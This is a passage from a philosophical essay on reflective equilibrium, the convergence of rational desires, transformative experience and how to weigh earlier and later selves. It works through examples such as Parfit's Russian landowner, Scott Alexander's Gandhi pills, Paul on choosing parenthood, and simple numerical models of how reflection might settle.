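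So far Marta has reached only a *narrow* equilibrium, in which she has tidied her initial judgments into principles. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight (2006) compares this to writing a grammar for the way someone already speaks. To reach a *wide* equilibrium, she also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology or philosophy. For example, she might ask whether her clients' children matter as much as her own, or read about what children remember of busy parents.

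Norman Daniels, who did the most to develop the wide version, added that these background theories need some support of their own. Suppose Marta believes that children need a parent's full attention at dinner, but only because she already feels guilty about the phone. Her belief then gives her no further reason to think the guilt is justified.

Rawls thought that a person would ideally consider every principle that her judgments might plausibly fit, along with all the relevant arguments, but he doubted that anyone could do this. A wide equilibrium is therefore another extrapolation. We can ask Marta what she thinks after a week of reflection, but we can only guess what she would think after considering all those principles and arguments.

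### Settling on bad views

Views can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that many people expect tails after a long run of heads. Some would also accept the general rule behind that expectation, a version of which Stich and Nisbett found in a nineteenth-century logic textbook. Someone who accepts both the rule and the expectation has brought them into equilibrium, but both are wrong, because earlier tosses of a fair coin don't affect the next one.

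One can reply, following Daniels, that she has reached only a narrow equilibrium. A wide one would include probability theory and the record of coin tosses, and her rule shouldn't survive them. But Stich later argued that even a wide equilibrium might contain strange rules, because people judge the new theories by the standards they already have.

In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a moral version of the problem. They described a man who judges, calmly and confidently, that he is morally required to kill people at random. Rawls's conditions concern how a person makes a judgment, not its content, so they don't exclude this one, and the man might keep it through all his later reflection. Defenders of the method answer that excluding his judgment in advance would require moral criteria, which ought to go through the process as well. Knight compares the man to a scientist so committed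 to creationism that correct laboratory procedure can't make his conclusions sound. T. M. Scanlon says we can grant that someone searched for equilibrium conscientiously without granting that his conclusions are justified.

Scanlon's reply seems right, but it means that a view can be in equilibrium without being justified. This matters less if we only want to know what the man wants. If he would keep his wish to kill through every fact and argument, then he may well want it deep down. The comparison between Huck and Himmler already gave us reason not to require deep wants to be good. Rawls described the search for equilibrium as "a kind of psychology", which suits a question about wants. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Rawls's partly psychological account with Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one.

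The gambler's mistake can matter more for deep wants, because her bad rule may affect what she wants. Suppose a struggling actor turns down every steady job because she thinks her many failures mean her big break is due. If we corrected her view of chance, she might no longer want to be an actor.

It is also unclear how far reflection may take a person from where she began. Michael DePaul allows for conversions, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to reject most of what she used to believe. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments some priority, so a person needs a reason to give them up. On DePaul's view, people can more easily shed prejudices they grew up with. But if Marta could end up with values that share nothing with her present ones, her final values may reflect Marx's views more than anything about her.

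Rawls accepted that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that the course of her reflection might decide which one she reached. Marta, for example, could have kept all three of her original judgments and gone on answering e-mail. She would have needed a longer principle, that she may break a promise to the children for work if someone would otherwise come to serious harm or if the children would hardly notice. Which equilibrium she reaches depends on how much she values a short principle, and she has no more to guide her on that than Giovanni did.

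Scanlon says that if we compare two equilibria and can't fault the choices that led to either, we may conclude that both are equally justified. He calls this pluralism, and it is a reasonable view of two theories of justice. But if Marta's own reflection could settle in either equilibrium, and the two differ on what kind of mother to be, there may be no fact about which kind she wants to be.

Joseph Raz complained that wide equilibrium is so inclusive that it just sends us back to ordinary philosophical argument. Scanlon largely agrees, but adds that the method does forbid treating any class of judgments as settled in advance or leaving out any class of considered judgments. Raz's complaint has some force here, because we can't tell from a method that admits every kind of argument whether the arguing will ever end. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*,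 note that almost nobody had tried to state the method formally, and they propose a model of their own. Much cruder models can show how reflection could fail to settle.

### Four ways reflection could go

Suppose Marta has to decide only how much to care about ambition and how much about ease. Let *v* be the weight she gives to ambition, so that at 0 she cares only about ease and at 1 only about ambition. A round of reflection takes her from *v* to a new weight, *R(v)*. The rules for *R* below are only illustrations. Nobody has measured *v*, and real values don't lie on a single line.

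In the first illustration, the easygoing Marta admires ambitious people and the ambitious Marta envies easygoing ones. Each wishes to be the other and gets her wish:

*R(v) = 1 − v*

If she starts at 0.2, she alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. This resembles what Yudkowsky calls muddle, since she objects to whichever state she is in. She would keep a weight of 0.5, because the rule leaves it unchanged, but she never reaches it, and she doesn't want it at either 0.2 or 0.8. So a set of values can be reflectively stable even though the person doesn't want it and would never arrive at it.

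Suppose she has the same wishes but moves only a quarter of the way toward them each time. At 0.2 she wishes to be at 0.8, which is 0.6 away, so she moves 0.15 and reaches 0.35. From there she wishes to be at 0.65, and moves to 0.425. The next step takes her to about 0.46, and she keeps getting closer to 0.5. If she moved three-quarters of the way each time, she would go from 0.2 to 0.65 to 0.425, overshooting 0.5 by less and less. Any partial step brings her closer to 0.5, and she cycles forever only if she moves the whole way each time.

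This favors Christiano's small steps. But it would be odd to conclude that Marta wanted a balanced life all along, because she settles at 0.5 partly because of how far she moves before asking herself again, which her wishes don't determine.

Order can matter too. Marta has two books to read. One is a memoir by a burned-out lawyer, and it halves whatever weight she gives to ambition. The other is the life of a great reformer, and it moves her halfway to 1. She starts at 0.5:

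- If she reads the memoir first, she drops to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625.
- If she reads about the reformer first, she rises to 0.75 and then drops to 0.375.

A person might end up leaning toward ambition if she reads two books in one order, and toward ease if she reads them in the other. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith worries about this even for an idealized person who eventually reads everything. He thinks much ordinary change happens this way. For example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca, and start spending time with libertarians.

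Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral cases influenced even professional philosophers' judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that people can learn about order effects and compensate for them. Marta, for example, could work out where each reading order would take her and choose the midpoint, 0.5. That is sensible, but taking the midpoint is another procedure, and she might have chosen a different one, such as trusting her second thoughts.

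In the last illustration, whichever way Marta leans, she leans further. If she is fairly ambitious, she makes ambitious friends and comes to admire them more, and if she is fairly easygoing, she makes easygoing friends. A rule that behaves like this is

*R(v) = 3v² − 2v³*

If she starts at 0.4, she moves to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, and on toward 0. If she starts at 0.6, she moves to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, and on toward 1. She would stay at exactly 0.5, but the slightest push would send her toward 0 or 1. A good night's sleep that moved her from 0.49 to 0.51 before she began could decide what she ends up valuing, and she would be content either way. Someone trying to predict her would also face a large spread, in Yudkowsky's sense, even if he knew the rule perfectly, because he could never measure her starting point exactly.

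### A condition for a single resting point

Reflection always settles in one place if each round shrinks the gap between any two starting points by at least some fixed proportion, such as a tenth. There is then exactly one resting point, and repeated rounds lead to it from every starting point. Mathematicians call a rule that shrinks gaps in this way a *contraction*.

We can see which of Marta's rules might be contractions by starting one Marta at 0.4 and another at 0.6, a gap of 0.2:

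| How they reflect | Where they are after one round | Gap | Is the rule a contraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each becomes her opposite | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| Each moves a quarter of the way | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Each reads the memoir, then the reformer's life | 0.6 and 0.65 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Each leans further the way she leans | 0.352 and 0.648 | 0.296 | No |

The condition guarantees a single resting point only if every round follows the same rule. Suppose Marta keeps rereading the two books in the same order. Wherever she starts, her position at the end of each round will approach two-thirds if she reads the memoir first, and one-third if she reads the reformer's life first.

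If reflection is a contraction in real people, thinking should make different people more alike, or at least make different possible versions of one person more alike. Psychology gives little support for this as a general rule. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and each said afterwards that its view had become stronger. The participants were reporting changes in their own opinions, and they read for only about an hour. Still, their reports fit the rule under which Marta moves further in the direction she already leans.

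The experiments with swapped photographs point the same way, since one unnoticed swap was often enough to change which face people chose later.

Long-term surveys of people's values, like Rokeach's, show only that people stay roughly where they are. Contraction requires people who start in different places to come together, so stability alone does not show it. Nobody can follow both the Marta who read the memoir first and the Marta who read it second, but researchers could randomly assign a large group of people to meet the same arguments in different orders, then check over several years whether the differences between the groups shrink. If they did, that would be some evidence for contraction, at least for the values studied.

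### Gandhi and the pills

A person can also drift to values she would have found abhorrent at the start, by small steps like those of the altruist who gave herself one free day after another. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment about Gandhi from LessWrong. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. But in a 2012 version by Scott Alexander, each pill reduces his aversion to murder by one percent and comes with a million dollars. He takes the first pill, because he could do a great deal of good with the money and a man with 99 percent of Gandhi's aversion to murder isn't dangerous. When he gets the same offer again, he minds murder slightly less, so he has slightly less reason to refuse.

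To see how far he should go, suppose that losing *d* points of aversion at once seems as bad to him as losing *d²*/10 million dollars.

1. One pill costs him the equivalent of $100,000 and brings in $1 million, so he accepts it.
2. A hundred pills at once would cost him the equivalent of $1 billion and bring in $100 million, so he refuses them.
3. If he gets the pills one at a time, and always measures the next loss from where he now stands, each looks as good as the first. He takes all hundred.

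The original Gandhi values *n* pills at (*n* − *n²*/10) million dollars. This value is highest at five pills, and beyond ten he would rather never have started. So he should stop at five, with 95 percent of his original aversion left. But he will then want another pill, so he has to bind himself in advance. Alexander recommends this kind of remedy, in which a person chooses a limit early and sets a penalty for crossing it.

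Gandhi's story is an imperfect model of reflection, because the pills change him, and he takes them for the money, not because anyone has given him a reason to care less about murder. But a series of arguments could also change someone's values in small steps. A pacifist might accept that he may restrain an attacker, then that he may injure one, then that he may kill one to save a child, and then that he may kill someone who will probably attack next year. He might find each argument reasonable and each conclusion only a small departure from what he already believes.

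Most of us also admire some changes that happen this way. A boy who grows up in Huck's Missouri believing that helping a slave escape is theft might come to doubt this in one case, then in several, and be an abolitionist by forty. The boy would have found that man abhorrent. If he had set himself a limit in advance, as Gandhi should, he would have stayed a defender of slavery. So reflection hasn't necessarily gone wrong when it leads a person to values she would have rejected at the start. Gandhi's change looks like corruption and the boy's like progress partly because we already think murder and slavery are wrong.

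### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith once argued, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that we have reason to expect rational people to converge on the same desires. He held that what is desirable is what everyone would want if they were fully rational. By his definition, a fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and has coherent and unified desires. Smith needed agreement among all *possible* rational beings, because actual people might agree by accident. If everyone alive happened to want nothing but pleasure, their agreement wouldn't show that pleasure was desirable, since they could have wanted something else.

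Smith thought that people with different desires could come to agree through moral argument. Moral arguments change people's beliefs about what is desirable, and he thought that a person with a coherent mind will come to desire what she believes is desirable. He expected everyone's beliefs to converge as the arguments improved and people became better at following them, and their desires to converge as a result.

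A blog post called *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) argues that we have just as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent sets of desires as among fully coherent sets of *a priori* beliefs, the kind people can justify by thinking alone, as in mathematics. This will convince only those who already think the two cases are alike. We expect careful people to agree about a sum because we think it has a correct answer, but those who doubt that desires will converge usually doubt that there are correct answers about what to want for its own sake.

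Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, first asks what people would have to agree about for their desires to converge. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome, but only you want the cake for yourself. Smith has in mind agreement in which each of us wants the same thing for himself. How precisely we describe the thing also matters. Two people may both want to hear music although only one wants to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, and agreement about music in general wouldn't be worth much.

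Tastes seem to be an obvious counterexample to convergence, because some people prefer chocolate ice cream and others vanilla, and no amount of information is likely to change that. Smith answers that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances, so all rational people could agree that someone who likes chocolate should have chocolate. Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for everything, and he uses a distinction from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, so this is a matter of taste. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he later comes to want to be, so this is an *ideal*. Full convergence would require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share the ideals.

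Some ideals aren't moral. Gibbard calls an ideal *existential* if it is a fundamental choice of what kind of person to be, and the person who makes it doesn't think reason requires it. One of Sobel's examples is someone who wants to dress fashionably even in a future where she no longer cares about fashion. He argues that if rational people converged completely, either they would have no existential ideals or those ideals would turn out to be required by reason.

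This part of Sobel's paper matters most for deep wants. Ines may want to be solitary even if she comes to enjoy company, without thinking that sociable people are making a mistake. It is hard to believe that full rationality would require her to give up this ideal or start recommending it to everyone.

Sobel also rejects Smith's claim that there would be no reasons for action unless rational people converged. On Smith's view, if someone deliberated perfectly and then learned that other perfect deliberators wanted different things, she would have no reason to avoid pain, or even to choose an ice cream flavor she likes over one that disgusts her. Sobel finds this absurd. He thinks that liking chocolate better than vanilla is enough to give him a reason to choose it.

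Smith's evidence for convergence was mostly historical. He said that moral argument has tended to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked as stuck as ours do. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, a later paper on this claim, calls it the Historical Thesis. Sobel replied that much past agreement had little to do with good reasoning. In his account, people got their facts and logic wrong, or they argued with people who were in no position to object. Often they already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary, and some won because they were persuasive rather than right.

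To support his prediction, Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and sound argument. He endorsed Derek Parfit's remark that non-religious ethics is at a very early stage. Sobel points out that if that is right, most past agreement relied on religious authority and is therefore a poor guide to what fully informed people would think.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) conceded that his 1994 argument for convergence fails, though not for Sobel's reasons. He credits Kelly and McGrath with raising the serious problem. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon (evidently modeled on Peter Singer and Scanlon). Each brings his views into reflective equilibrium, studies the other's premises, and finds grounds that satisfy him for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say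 which is an ideal reasoner, we would have to know whose premises are credible. It would be circular to say that the credible premises are the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that there is such a truth. Smith had tried to exclude people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now thinks he never showed how to identify them without assuming the right answers.

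Smith still defends a shared morality, but he now tries to derive it from what it is to be an agent. We can rank parasites without any moral assumptions, by how well they live off their hosts, because the standard comes from what a parasite is. He thinks we can rank agents in a similar way. An agent knows things about the world and acts to satisfy its desires. The best agents have the greatest capacity to do what they have reason to do, and use it most reliably. He argues that moral requirements follow from this for every agent capable of reflection, whatever it wants.

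Smith's new argument avoids the problem of Singer and Scanlon because it doesn't start from anyone's moral judgments. But an agent might ask why it should care about being a good example of its kind. David Enoch raised a similar question in 2006 against earlier theories that based morality on agency. Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it gives all agents the same moral obligations, and Ines could meet all of hers in a house full of friends or alone on the coast.

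Recent writers tend to expect only partial agreement. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people in a good future would both recognize what is best and be motivated to pursue it. People might learn what is best and not care enough to act on it, and if there is no moral truth independent of human attitudes, it is hard to see why everyone's reflection should lead to the same views. They put more hope in partial agreement, combined with trade and compromise between people who still disagree.

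Rawls came to a similar view about politics. In his later work, utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers each reach their own equilibrium, but they can all support certain liberal principles for different reasons. One person's possible equilibria might overlap in the same way. All four extrapolated Martas wanted to be patient with her children. A purely ambitious Marta might want this too, because she wants to excel as a mother, and so might a purely easygoing Marta, because she hates quarrels.

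## Choices that change the person who judges them

The ambitious Marta and the easygoing Marta may agree about patience, but where they disagree, one of them has to give way. A person who expects to change can try to make sure it is her later self. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who tries this. In several years he will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist.

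Years later his ideals have faded. He asks her to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from her promise. Parfit finds it understandable that she might think he can't release her, because she made the promise to a young man who is no longer there.

The case differs from that of a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's later pleas because addiction impairs his judgment. The middle-aged Russian has no such impairment. He has thought about it and no longer wants to give his land away.

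### The claims of the earlier and the later self

Parfit's explanation depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Two periods of a life are *connected* to the extent that direct links join them, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that the person later acts on, or a lasting trait of character. They are *continuous* if a chain of such links joins them. A man of fifty may remember nothing about a certain day when he was ten, but his memory is continuous if on every day in between he remembered the day before. Connectedness may be weak between a man's youth and his middle age.

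On what Parfit calls the Complex View, being the same person consists in relations like these, much as being the same nation does. A historian can write about one England or divide its history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England. We can likewise divide a life into successive *selves* when someone's character or convictions change a great deal. On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact that holds completely or not at all, so the landowner is still the man who asked for the promise and can release his wife from it. Parfit claims that the Complex View makes her attitude more plausible, but he doesn't claim to prove that she should refuse him.

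Several considerations favor the young man. His wife made her promise to him, and he foresaw the change and rejected it in advance while thinking clearly. The landowner's contentment with his new opinions is weak evidence that they are better, since the woman who read the egoist novel was also content with hers.

But the landowner can use Parfit's principles as well. Parfit finds it plausible that a promise binds only the self who makes it. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that the young man is then trying to sign away the inheritance of another self, whom he has no right to bind. People may dispose of property without asking their heirs, but only if they already own it. A father may leave his own house to charity, but he can't give away the house that his son is going to inherit from an aunt. Likewise, if the Russian's ideals fade before he inherits, the young man is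 trying to give away land that another self will inherit.

Beck adds that the wife has changed too. If her connections to her younger self are too weak to bind her to her promise, she may consent. If they are strong enough to bind her, her husband's connections to his younger self may also be strong enough for him to release her, since she made the promise to the whole man and not just to the socialist in him. Beck also suggests that if losing his ideals counts as a death, she is now his widow and has no say as his wife. This shows that one can't apply the idea of successive selves only where it helps the young man.

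Readers may also sympathize with him in large part because of his ideals. Suppose instead that a contented young aristocrat fears that he will become a socialist. He signs a document that will stop him from giving his land away without his wife's consent, and makes her promise to withhold it. At forty-five he is a socialist, and he begs her to let him help the peasants. Few people would think she owes it to the young aristocrat to refuse. In Parfit's 1984 version of the original story, which Beck quotes, the young man calls his later self "corrupted", but the two selves would disagree about whether the change is a corruption.

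### What she can't know before she chooses

The young Russian at least has a clear picture of the landowner he might become. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people often lack such a picture when they make the biggest choices of their lives. Her main example is having a first child. Our culture encourages prospective parents to imagine life with a child, compare it with life without one, and choose whichever seems better. Paul thinks nobody can rationally choose this way.

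She starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of color vision, but she learns something when she first sees red, namely what it is like. Paul adds that Mary can't know beforehand whether seeing red will thrill or frighten her, or how strongly, so she can't say how good or bad it will be for her. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what she couldn't have known without it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A *transformative experience* does both, and Paul thinks that for most people having a first child is one. Her argument runs like this:

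1. To choose rationally, a person has to put at least a rough value on each outcome.
2. A woman who is deciding whether to have a child wants to decide by what it would be like for her.
3. She can't know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
4. So she can't put even a rough value on that outcome.
5. So she can't rationally choose on this basis, either to have a child or to remain childless.

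Paul's prospective parent is more like someone who holds a lottery ticket without knowing what the prize is than like a gambler who knows what he could win but not whether he will. Cautious rules for choosing don't help her. One of them, *maximin*, recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in the Midwest can use it to choose steak over an unusual seafood dish because she knows what bad seafood is like. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything similar, can't use it because she doesn't know how bad the worst outcome would be.

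If the experience is also personally transformative, she has a second problem, because it will change the preferences she is judging by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a prospective parent who doesn't value sleep, but may value it very differently once a screaming infant needs food every few hours. Even if she had pictured the broken nights accurately, she would have misjudged them by relying on her old preferences.

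Many of the philosophers the encyclopedia entry surveys reply that a prospective parent knows more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that some people, such as graduate students, already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that partial knowledge like this often lets someone judge how likely she is to find the experience desirable.

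Paul answers Harman that a woman who learned enough from raising a sibling was already transformed by doing so. That may be so, but many people know something relevant without having been transformed. A woman who hates noise and needs hours alone each day has some reason to expect a harder time as a mother than a woman who doesn't, even if neither knows what it will be like to hold her own child. Paul's fourth step follows only if such a woman has no reasonable estimate at all, not even a poor one.

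Nomy Arpaly thinks we fail to foresee what a new experience will be like because we have poor imaginations. For example, most people have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they could have worked it out. Her explanation is less convincing when a woman who has always been deaf is deciding whether to gain hearing, because the woman has no similar experience to work from.

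Someone might also know that an experience will be good without knowing what it will be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that pleases everyone who looks inside, although nobody can describe the experience. It would be rational to look. Paul replies that a person who looks for this reason isn't choosing by what the experience will be like, and that in such personal choices people should assign the values themselves instead of taking them from others. Her first point is correct, but it means she has shown at most that one common way of deciding is irrational, not that nobody can rationally decide to have a child. Her second point is less persuasive, because a woman who asks ten mothers who resemble her how they feel is still trying to find out whether she would like being a mother.

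Sarah Moss gives a better reason to be wary of testimony. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't tell which figure applies to her. People's reactions to parenthood may also depend on differences she can't see in advance, which would make the average less useful to her than it seems. But doctors have a similar problem whenever they prescribe a drug, and they cope by looking for evidence about patients who resemble their own.

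Paul has also suggested that a person might choose a new life to find out what it is like. This reason alone can't do much to settle the choice, because a woman who has never had a child also doesn't know what it is like to grow old without one.

### Weighing one self against another

Suppose Paul's critics are right, and Ines can learn roughly how she would feel in each of two lives. She still has to decide whose feelings count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew proposed a method for such choices in 2019. First, the person uses evidence about other people to estimate how her preferences will change. If 95 percent of new parents wished they were childless again, for example, a prospective parent would assume a 95 percent chance of coming to wish the same. Then she weights and combines the values of her past, present and future selves, and picks the option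 with the highest total.

Say that Ines, at twenty-five, is shy and wishes she were sociable. To keep things simple, leave out her past selves and suppose that she can predict her later scores exactly:

| | Staying shy | Becoming sociable |
|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 6 | 9 |
| Ines later, in the life she chose | 7 | 5 |

Now let *w* be the weight of her present self, and 1 − *w* the weight of whichever later self she becomes. The totals are

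*Staying = 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w*

*Changing = 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w*

Changing wins only if 5 + 4*w* is greater than 7 − *w*, which means *w* must be greater than 0.4. If her present self has a weight of 0.5, changing wins by 7 to 6.5, but at a weight of 0.3, staying wins by 6.7 to 6.2.

There are several plausible ways to set the weight. Ines could weight her selves by how long they last. Her twenty-five-year-old self would then get very little weight, and she should stay shy. She could instead give all the weight to the self who has to make the choice, and then she should change. Or she could borrow Parfit's idea of connectedness and count a later self for less if she is less like the present one. A later sociable Ines would be less like her present self than a later shy Ines would, so suppose the present self gets a weight of 0.3 in the total for staying but 0.6 in the total for changing.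 Changing then wins by 7.4 to 6.7, although it loses if the weight is 0.3 in both. On this method, the more a change alters Ines, the less her later objections count, which is strange if she is worried about losing herself.

Counting past selves can also change the result. Suppose Ines was proud of her shyness at fifteen and would have scored staying 8 and changing 2. If her fifteen-year-old self gets a weight of 0.2, and her present and later selves get 0.4 each, staying wins by 6.8 to 6. Most people would ignore the fifteen-year-old's scores, though David Boonin argues that past preferences matter.

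The theories of deep wants give a separate answer for each of these selves, so they don't settle which self's wants are Ines's deep wants. She may wholeheartedly want to be sociable at twenty-five and, after changing, just as wholeheartedly want to be shy at thirty-five, and each want may survive full information and long reflection. Similarly, the Russian may want deep down to give his land away when he is young and to keep it when he is middle-aged. Counting only the present want means giving the present self a weight of 1, which needs its own justification.

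More facts won't determine the weight *w*, because Ines could know every number in the table and still not know it. A rule that she wants something deep down only if every reasonable way of extrapolating her preferences agrees won't determine it either. If the reasonable weights run from 0.2 to 0.8, the rule gives no answer. If they all exceed 0.4, the rule implies that she wants to change, but someone must first decide which weights are reasonable.

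Ines's selves may also have used different scales when they marked the two lives out of ten. If the sociable Ines is a harsh marker, and her 5 is what the present Ines would call an 8, the total for changing is 8 + *w*, which beats staying whatever the weight. If her 5 is what the present Ines would call a 1, changing wins only if *w* is greater than two-thirds. We might learn from a theory of deep wants which life each self prefers, but not how strongly one self wants something compared with another.

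Pettigrew tries to make the scales comparable with what he calls a "matching intervals" solution. One might match the scales by finding something that matters equally to both selves, such as being free of toothache. If it is worth two points to the present Ines and one to the sociable Ines, then one of the sociable Ines's points is worth two of the present Ines's. But we would have to know that being free of toothache matters equally to both, and matching the size of the points still doesn't show how their zero points line up.

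Paul doubts that such comparisons are possible and thinks it inappropriate to treat one's future selves as if they were other people. The second objection is stronger for Ines, who hopes to be the sociable woman, than for the Russian, who already regards his later self as a stranger. Briggs instead proposes giving priority to preferences that a person actually has at some time over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, with no special weight for her present preferences. But the preferences Ines will actually have later depend on what she chooses, so she can't use them to decide without first settling how to compare the two possibilities.

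### Wanting what one doesn't yet understand

Pettigrew's method treats each self's values as finished. Chater thinks people never have finished values, because they make up their wants on the spot. A more attractive version of his view is that people do create what they want to be, but over years and with effort. Rosati pointed out that choosing a life can mean choosing which sensibilities to cultivate, and Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes people in the middle of doing so, whom she calls *aspirants*.

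One of her aspirants wants to appreciate classical music but doesn't yet. He arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so he won't back out and see a movie instead. He pinches himself to stay awake, and he cares what his music teacher thinks of him. Nobody who loved music would need to do these things. But he suspects the music has something worth hearing, and he knows he has only partly grasped it.

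It is hard to say what this man wants deep down. He doesn't yet want to listen for the music's own sake, since it puts him to sleep. He doesn't just want his teacher's approval either, because he would be disappointed if that was all he got. Years later he may say he has found what he was after all along, but at the start he couldn't have said what it was.

Callard contrasts the aspirant with an investment banker whose story Jean Hampton took from the newspapers. As a teenager the banker wanted to be a clown, but his parents discouraged him, and he went to MIT, then Silicon Valley, then Wall Street. One day he realized that if he stayed he would end up close to death without ever having gone to clown school, so he quit and enrolled. It makes sense to say that he wanted deep down to be a clown. He had very little to learn about what he wanted and only had to resist the people who wanted something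 else for him, whereas the man at the symphony does not yet have a fully formed desire to return to.

The aspirant also differs from a patient, who knows she wants a cure and can leave the rest to her doctor. He can get help from teachers and friends, but he can't leave it to them to work out why music matters, because he is trying to learn this for himself.

Callard uses aspiration to escape a dilemma she adapts from Galen Strawson, which seems to show that nobody can give herself new values. If a new value follows from values a person already had, as when a woman who cares about her health comes to care about exercise, she has only worked out what her old values implied. If it doesn't follow from them, it seems to have come from chance or from other people, so she hasn't changed herself. Callard answers that a person can partly grasp a value that doesn't follow from her others and then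 work to grasp it better, so that the new value is her own doing.

On this account the later self sets the standard. The aspirant hopes that the person he is trying to be would approve of him, rather than approving of that person in advance. The man goes to the symphony because of desires he has now, so Callard isn't claiming that the future causes the past. But whether his efforts are going well depends on what he will hear when he has learned to listen. Similarly, a beginner's wrong notes are wrong by the standard of a piece she can't play yet.

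The young Russian made the opposite arrangement, in which his later self has to answer to his earlier one. Both arrangements can be sensible. The Russian thinks he already understands his ideals and may lose his grip on them, while the man at the symphony thinks he doesn't yet understand music. Perhaps authority should go to whichever self understands the value better. But the Russian's older self, the landowner, may say he understands property and peasants much better than he did at twenty-five, and his younger self would call this an excuse.

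Callard's account also offers an answer to Paul. A woman can have a partial sense of why raising a child would be good, and act on that sense, without being able to put a value on what the experience will be like. She expects to learn most of the reason by raising the child.

### No imagined self has the last word

The aspirant looks up to a self he is working to become, but Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, thinks people can refuse to look up to any imagined self. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. If a person's real values are whatever his idealized self would value, the friend might have to admit that his real values are Voldemort's.

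Carlsmith thinks the friend doesn't have to admit this. If the friend would become a Voldemort under conditions he had thought ideal, that is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. He can reject the Voldemort and the parts of himself that would produce one. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," Carlsmith writes, and he thinks this would be true even if every idealization procedure led to the same self.

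He supports this with a distinction between passive and active ethics, for which he draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang. A passive person tries to discover the right standard and conform to it. Suppose she believes that she should do whatever she would do if she had full information. Now give her full information and let her ask what she should do:

1. She should do whatever she would do with full information.
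2. She now has full information, so she asks what she would do.
3. She would do what she should do.
4. So she has to ask again what she should do.

She can end this only by choosing, without waiting to find out what she would choose. If Carlsmith is right, even a perfect extrapolation of Ines would at some point require a choice that her existing wants don't settle.

Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes two ways a choice can change who someone is. In Paul's examples, an experience that follows the choice, such as having a child, changes the person. In other cases, the choice itself changes her. A woman who commits herself to a friend or a cause may be different from that moment. Committing herself to one life could likewise give Fatima the settled want that nobody could find by studying her.

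This view explains things that are puzzling on the other views, such as why different extrapolations of the same person can disagree when none contains an error, and why people hold one another responsible for what they become. A man who says that deep down he is just a coward is treating a decision as a discovery, and his friends may reasonably tell him that whether he is one is still up to him.

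People who think this way can still consult imagined selves as advisors. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself, not much smarter than he is, that can go anywhere in space and time and replay events to see how they might have gone. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost copying itself and building a civilization. He trusts the ghosts at first, but less as they become harder to recognize.

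Choice has limits, however. Taylor pointed out that Sartre's young man can't end his dilemma just by declaring that his mother no longer has a claim on him. Carlsmith accepts that some ways of changing are harder than others and some are impossible. Carlsmith's friend is distressed by the Voldemort only because he already hates cruelty, so his choice to reject that self doesn't create his standard from nothing.

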